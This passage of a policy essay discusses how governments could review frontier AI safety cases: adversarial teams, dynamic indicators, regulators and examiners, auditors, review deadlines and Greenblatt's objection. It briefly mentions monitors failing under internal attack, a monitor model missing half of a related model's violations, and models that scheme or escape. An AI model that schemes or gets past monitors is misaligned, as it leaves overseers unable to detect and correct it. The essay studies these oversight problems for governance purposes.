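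A team assigned to challenge the safety case can exaggerate risks, because almost any disaster is conceivable. Its members should meet the same standards as the developer, identifying the step in the argument that fails and giving evidence that it does. They need the same access as the assessors, and they should send their report directly to the decision-maker so that colleagues who have come to favour the case cannot soften it. Rotating assessors through the team would stop it from becoming a group of permanent objectors whom everyone ignores.

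### Events that reopen a decision

An accepted safety case can become outdated because the system it describes will soon change. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and co-authors, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars to keep a case up to date. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check against the current system, and attaches measurements called safety performance indicators to its claims. When a measurement crosses its limit, the software flags the claims that depend on that measurement, and people revise the case.

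A developer might claim, for example, that it repairs every serious bypass of its safeguards within seven days. The indicator would be the age of the oldest unrepaired bypass. If that age exceeded seven days, the claim and every conclusion that depends on it would lose their support, and the regulator could be alerted at the same time as the developer. An indicator can only track an assumption that somebody has written down, and Cârlan and co-authors still put the correctness of the original argument first, particularly for severe risks.

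Using more indicators also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent indicators, each crossing its limit by chance in 1% of weeks, at least one would do so in about 18% of weeks, or nine to ten weeks a year. A regulator that reopened the whole case each time would soon stop reading the alerts. The regulator should instead review only the claims that depend on the indicator that crossed its limit.

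Some events should reopen a decision without waiting for an indicator:

- a change to the model, its tools, its safeguards or its users that goes beyond what the case allowed for;
- a serious incident or near miss, including one at another developer whose case rests on the same assumption;
- a new method of attack or elicitation that would probably have changed a test result;
- the discovery that the developer withheld evidence;
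- the expiry date.

The first of these resembles a recommendation from a committee of British MPs that material changes in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment. In the American scenario, Unicorn AI hands much of its own testing to AI agents, which raises the share of automated work in that category by more than 40%, so the company must tell its examiners within four business days. Incident reports also need to be quick. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by California's governor recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

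While a decision is being reconsidered, someone has to decide whether people may keep using the model. A sensible default would be to suspend whatever depends on the damaged claim. If the evidence for a coding agent's containment fails, the developer could switch off the agent but keep the ordinary chat service running. A suspension order would be credible if developers demonstrated, as the panel proposes, that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

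### Who sets the limit, who assesses and who decides

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards, including undefined risk thresholds, no statutory access to models and no power to halt deployment. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services.

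This design suits AISI's work with companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offers AISI's expertise to help companies with independent evaluation and asks them to work with it on new standards. Companies may speak less freely to an adviser that can also punish them, and staff who helped design a safeguard would find it hard to judge it impartially later. The separation also makes political favours more visible, because a minister who wanted to help one company would have to change the published limit for all of them.

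The drawback is that two bodies would compete for the same few experts. A regulator without technical staff of its own could not tell whether AISI's evidence answered the legal question. Information could also get lost between the two bodies, as it did among FAA officials during the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator would need at least enough specialists to read a safety case and question both AISI and the developer.

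In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November proposal, would place a team of federal examiners inside each of the most advanced developers, with full access to facilities and models. The arrangement is based on bank supervision and nuclear plants. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a common scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. This would give examiners definite requirements to enforce. But new tools can make the same AI model more dangerous within months, whereas a pathogen's danger changes slowly, so the developer should still have to argue that the listed safeguards are enough for its own system.

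Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants resident examiners. In its scenario, a team of 10 to 12 stays with the company indefinitely, reading test results, red-team reports and records of who raised which concern with whom. After two years, the lead examiner would notice that a test which used to take six weeks now takes two, and ask why. A visiting assessor could easily miss the change. But residents may come to see the company's problems as its managers do. The scenario leaves the testing to visitors who specialise in one risk and compare all the developers, which partly guards against this.

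Others would rely more on private evaluators. Amodei would accept testing by government agencies, by outside organisations they license, or both. Under Anthropic's draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered evaluators would regularly review each developer and report imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill takes a more cautious approach to stopping a model. Only the department could seek to block one, by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model.

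| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who assesses | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Ministers | AISI and independent evaluators | A new regulator |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, through a hazard scale | Resident federal examiners | No stated power |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The developer, above federal minimum standards | Resident examiners and visiting testers | The developer's own rule, enforced by the regulator; emergency orders |
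| American AI Security Act (MeriTalk) | Commerce Department regulations | NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill (Baker Botts) | The statute | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| California panel (Jefferson Public Radio) | State standards | Licensed private auditors | State officials, if the company refuses to act |

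Anthropic's draft bill protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it requires the government to prove danger. The department could not stop a model over an untested safeguard unless it could also show a near-term disaster. This power seems narrower than the one Amodei describes in his November essay, where the government could block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". A safety case has much less force under the draft, because a developer could submit a poor one and still release its model.

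### Staff and pay

Unicorn AI is the twelfth company to come under the fictional law, so resident teams of 10 to 12 at each company would require 120 to 144 examiners, not counting visiting testers. If each examiner cost $300,000 a year, which is an assumption, the total would be $36 million to $43 million a year. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that CAISI, the American testing centre, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. It gives the centre's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At the same assumed cost, $10 million would pay for 33 people and no computing power. For comparison, the last step of one British reactor assessment used more than 40 specialist inspectors.

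The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can recruit people with the right skills. The obvious remedy is higher pay, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario gives the testing laboratory special powers over hiring and salaries. Opponents can fairly object that such salaries are unfair to other officials and that no government can match a frontier developer's offer. But a regulator needs to recruit only a few dozen people, some of whom would accept less money for the independence and access the job offers. Banning reviewers from joining a developer soon after reviewing its models would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also deter some applicants.

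Developers could fund the review through a levy, as nuclear companies do in Britain. If twelve companies split $43 million equally, each would pay about $3.6 million. Anthropic's June policy framework would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, so each company's share would be under 1% of either figure. Funding is therefore a weak reason to keep the review body small, and the number of qualified people limits its size more.

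### Access and secrecy

Assessors can find more problems when they have more access. A METR researcher discovered how easily Anthropic's monitors failed only by attacking them from inside the company. Developers reply that each additional person with access to model weights gives a thief or a foreign agency another possible way to get them. That is a good argument against copying weights to a government office, but a weaker one against letting assessors work on the developer's premises with its logs, staff and test systems. Where the government needs its own isolated environment, as in the American scenario, it should have to make a containment case for that environment too.

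In the same scenario, Unicorn AI's framework is public, but the letter of findings on its hacking test, the company's reply and the halt to internal use are secret. This secrecy lets a company admit a fault without inviting attackers to exploit it, but customers never learn that the government found the test too weak, and outsiders cannot judge whether the examiners were strict. It would be better to publish the finding once the developer has fixed the problem, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the British committee wants companies, citizens and MPs to be able to find out who decided the limits, what evidence they used and how to contest them. Publishing only the verdict would not give them that information.

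### Private auditors and conflicts of interest

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should get deep and secure access because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Private firms can hire faster and pay more than a ministry. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, thinks outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

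Auditors also depend on developers for future contracts. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, Jefferson Public Radio reports. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but still depends on companies for access. The California panel suggests licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and considering having state officials assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

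If a company can pick its auditor, a firm that passes weak safety cases gains customers, and revoking licences helps only after somebody notices. Assigning auditors to companies would solve most of this problem, because a strict auditor would not lose business. The government would still have to reassess some of the auditors' cases itself to know which licences to revoke, so private auditors would reduce the number of assessors it needs but could not replace all of them.

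### AI tools for reviewers

Assessors may receive far more test transcripts than they can read, so they will need AI to search them. Suppose 50 of 100,000 transcripts show a serious violation, and a tool flags 90% of the violations and 2% of the harmless transcripts. It would flag about 2,044 transcripts, including 45 of the violations. A team could read those in a few weeks. The tool would miss five violations among nearly 98,000 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts would almost certainly include none of the five. To estimate the share of violations the tool misses, assessors would have to plant known violations among the transcripts before running it.

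The AI tool may also share the faults of the model under review. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed about half of a related model's violations when it read the full reasoning. Reviewers should use a model from another developer where they can and keep a record of what the tool did. They can let it select documents but should never let it decide whether a claim is sound.

### When time runs out

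Several American proposals let the developer deploy if the government misses its review deadline. The American AI Security Act is one, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law the same way. Khan also notes that CAISI could not block a release in any case, so the strength of the check would depend on CAISI's staffing. In the Unicorn AI scenario, testers can get more time only for cause and by written request, on the reasoning that a review without a timetable would delay release indefinitely.

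The worry about delay is legitimate, because an official could hold up a model for months without ever having to defend a refusal, and a government could use delay to punish a company it disliked. But release by default rewards developers for overwhelming the regulator. A body with two teams, each needing 60 days for a review, can complete about twelve reviews a year. If developers submit twenty models, the other eight reach the public unreviewed. A legislature could produce the same result by cutting the body's budget.

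A regulator could limit delay without giving up the review. It could have one extension, with published reasons. If it missed the extended deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision within days. The court would rule only on whether the regulator was late, and the model would stay unreleased until the regulator decided. Automatic release after a missed deadline would do little harm where the new model closely resembles an accepted one and stays within that model's limits, but it should never apply to open weights.

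### Reporting duties first, or powers to refuse

A government could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases and report incidents, and only later take the power to refuse approval. Assessors would gain experience before their mistakes could block a useful product, as they would in the provisional bodies that Buhl and colleagues suggest. The government would also learn from the first cases which evidence developers can produce.

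The objection to starting with reporting duties is that the early years may be the dangerous ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about safety, and reporting duties alone would not guarantee it either. Amodei once favoured starting with transparency rules, but in June 2026 he argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release. In the United States, politics may determine whether reporting duties or binding regulation comes first. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress passed.

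As a compromise, the government could introduce reporting duties and a narrow emergency power together. For the first year, assessors would issue full but non-binding verdicts on real cases, and the government could halt a model only if the danger was serious and immediate. At the end of the year, it could compare the verdicts with later incidents and with the results of trials in which researchers had planted flaws. The law should set the date when refusals become binding, because a temporary voluntary scheme can easily last for years.

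### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that developers will make high-assurance safety cases, meaning thorough arguments that the risk of catastrophe is very low, if progress is fast. Such a case would require strong evidence that a powerful model is not scheming and that capable states cannot steal its weights, and there may be too little time to get either. He also expects companies unable to make such a case to continue anyway, because their competitors would. He would rather have them report honestly how large the risk is.

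Later events partly support this. OpenAI treats full safety cases for training as an aspiration. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists voluntary steps by Anthropic, and Stanton reports that one was to delay training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. This two-month delay shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down on its own, but not that it would stop for as long as a high-assurance case might take.

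Greenblatt's prediction is mainly about companies acting on their own. A law that allowed release only with an accepted safety case would change their incentives, but it would not make the science easier. If nobody could write a sound case, the regulator would have to refuse every model above the threshold, and ministers would come under great pressure to lower the standard without admitting it. With honest estimates, they would at least know what risk they were accepting.

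Such estimates need checking too. A developer that reports a 2% risk has a reason to prefer that number to 10%, and an assessor can test it only by examining the claims and evidence behind it. Feakins and colleagues give a similar reply to Greenblatt, since they regard collecting evidence about risk as the purpose of a safety case. Anthropic's risk reports already combine the two approaches by estimating a risk and setting out the argument for the estimate, which allowed METR to find unsupported steps.

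The review procedure can handle such a case. The developer would state its best estimate of the risk and argue for it, and the assessors would report whether the evidence supports that figure. If the supported figure is above the legal limit, the regulator refuses to allow the release. A minister who wants the model released anyway, perhaps because a hostile state is about to deploy a similar one, should need a separate legal power to overrule the regulator, and should have to publish the estimate and the reasons for accepting that risk.
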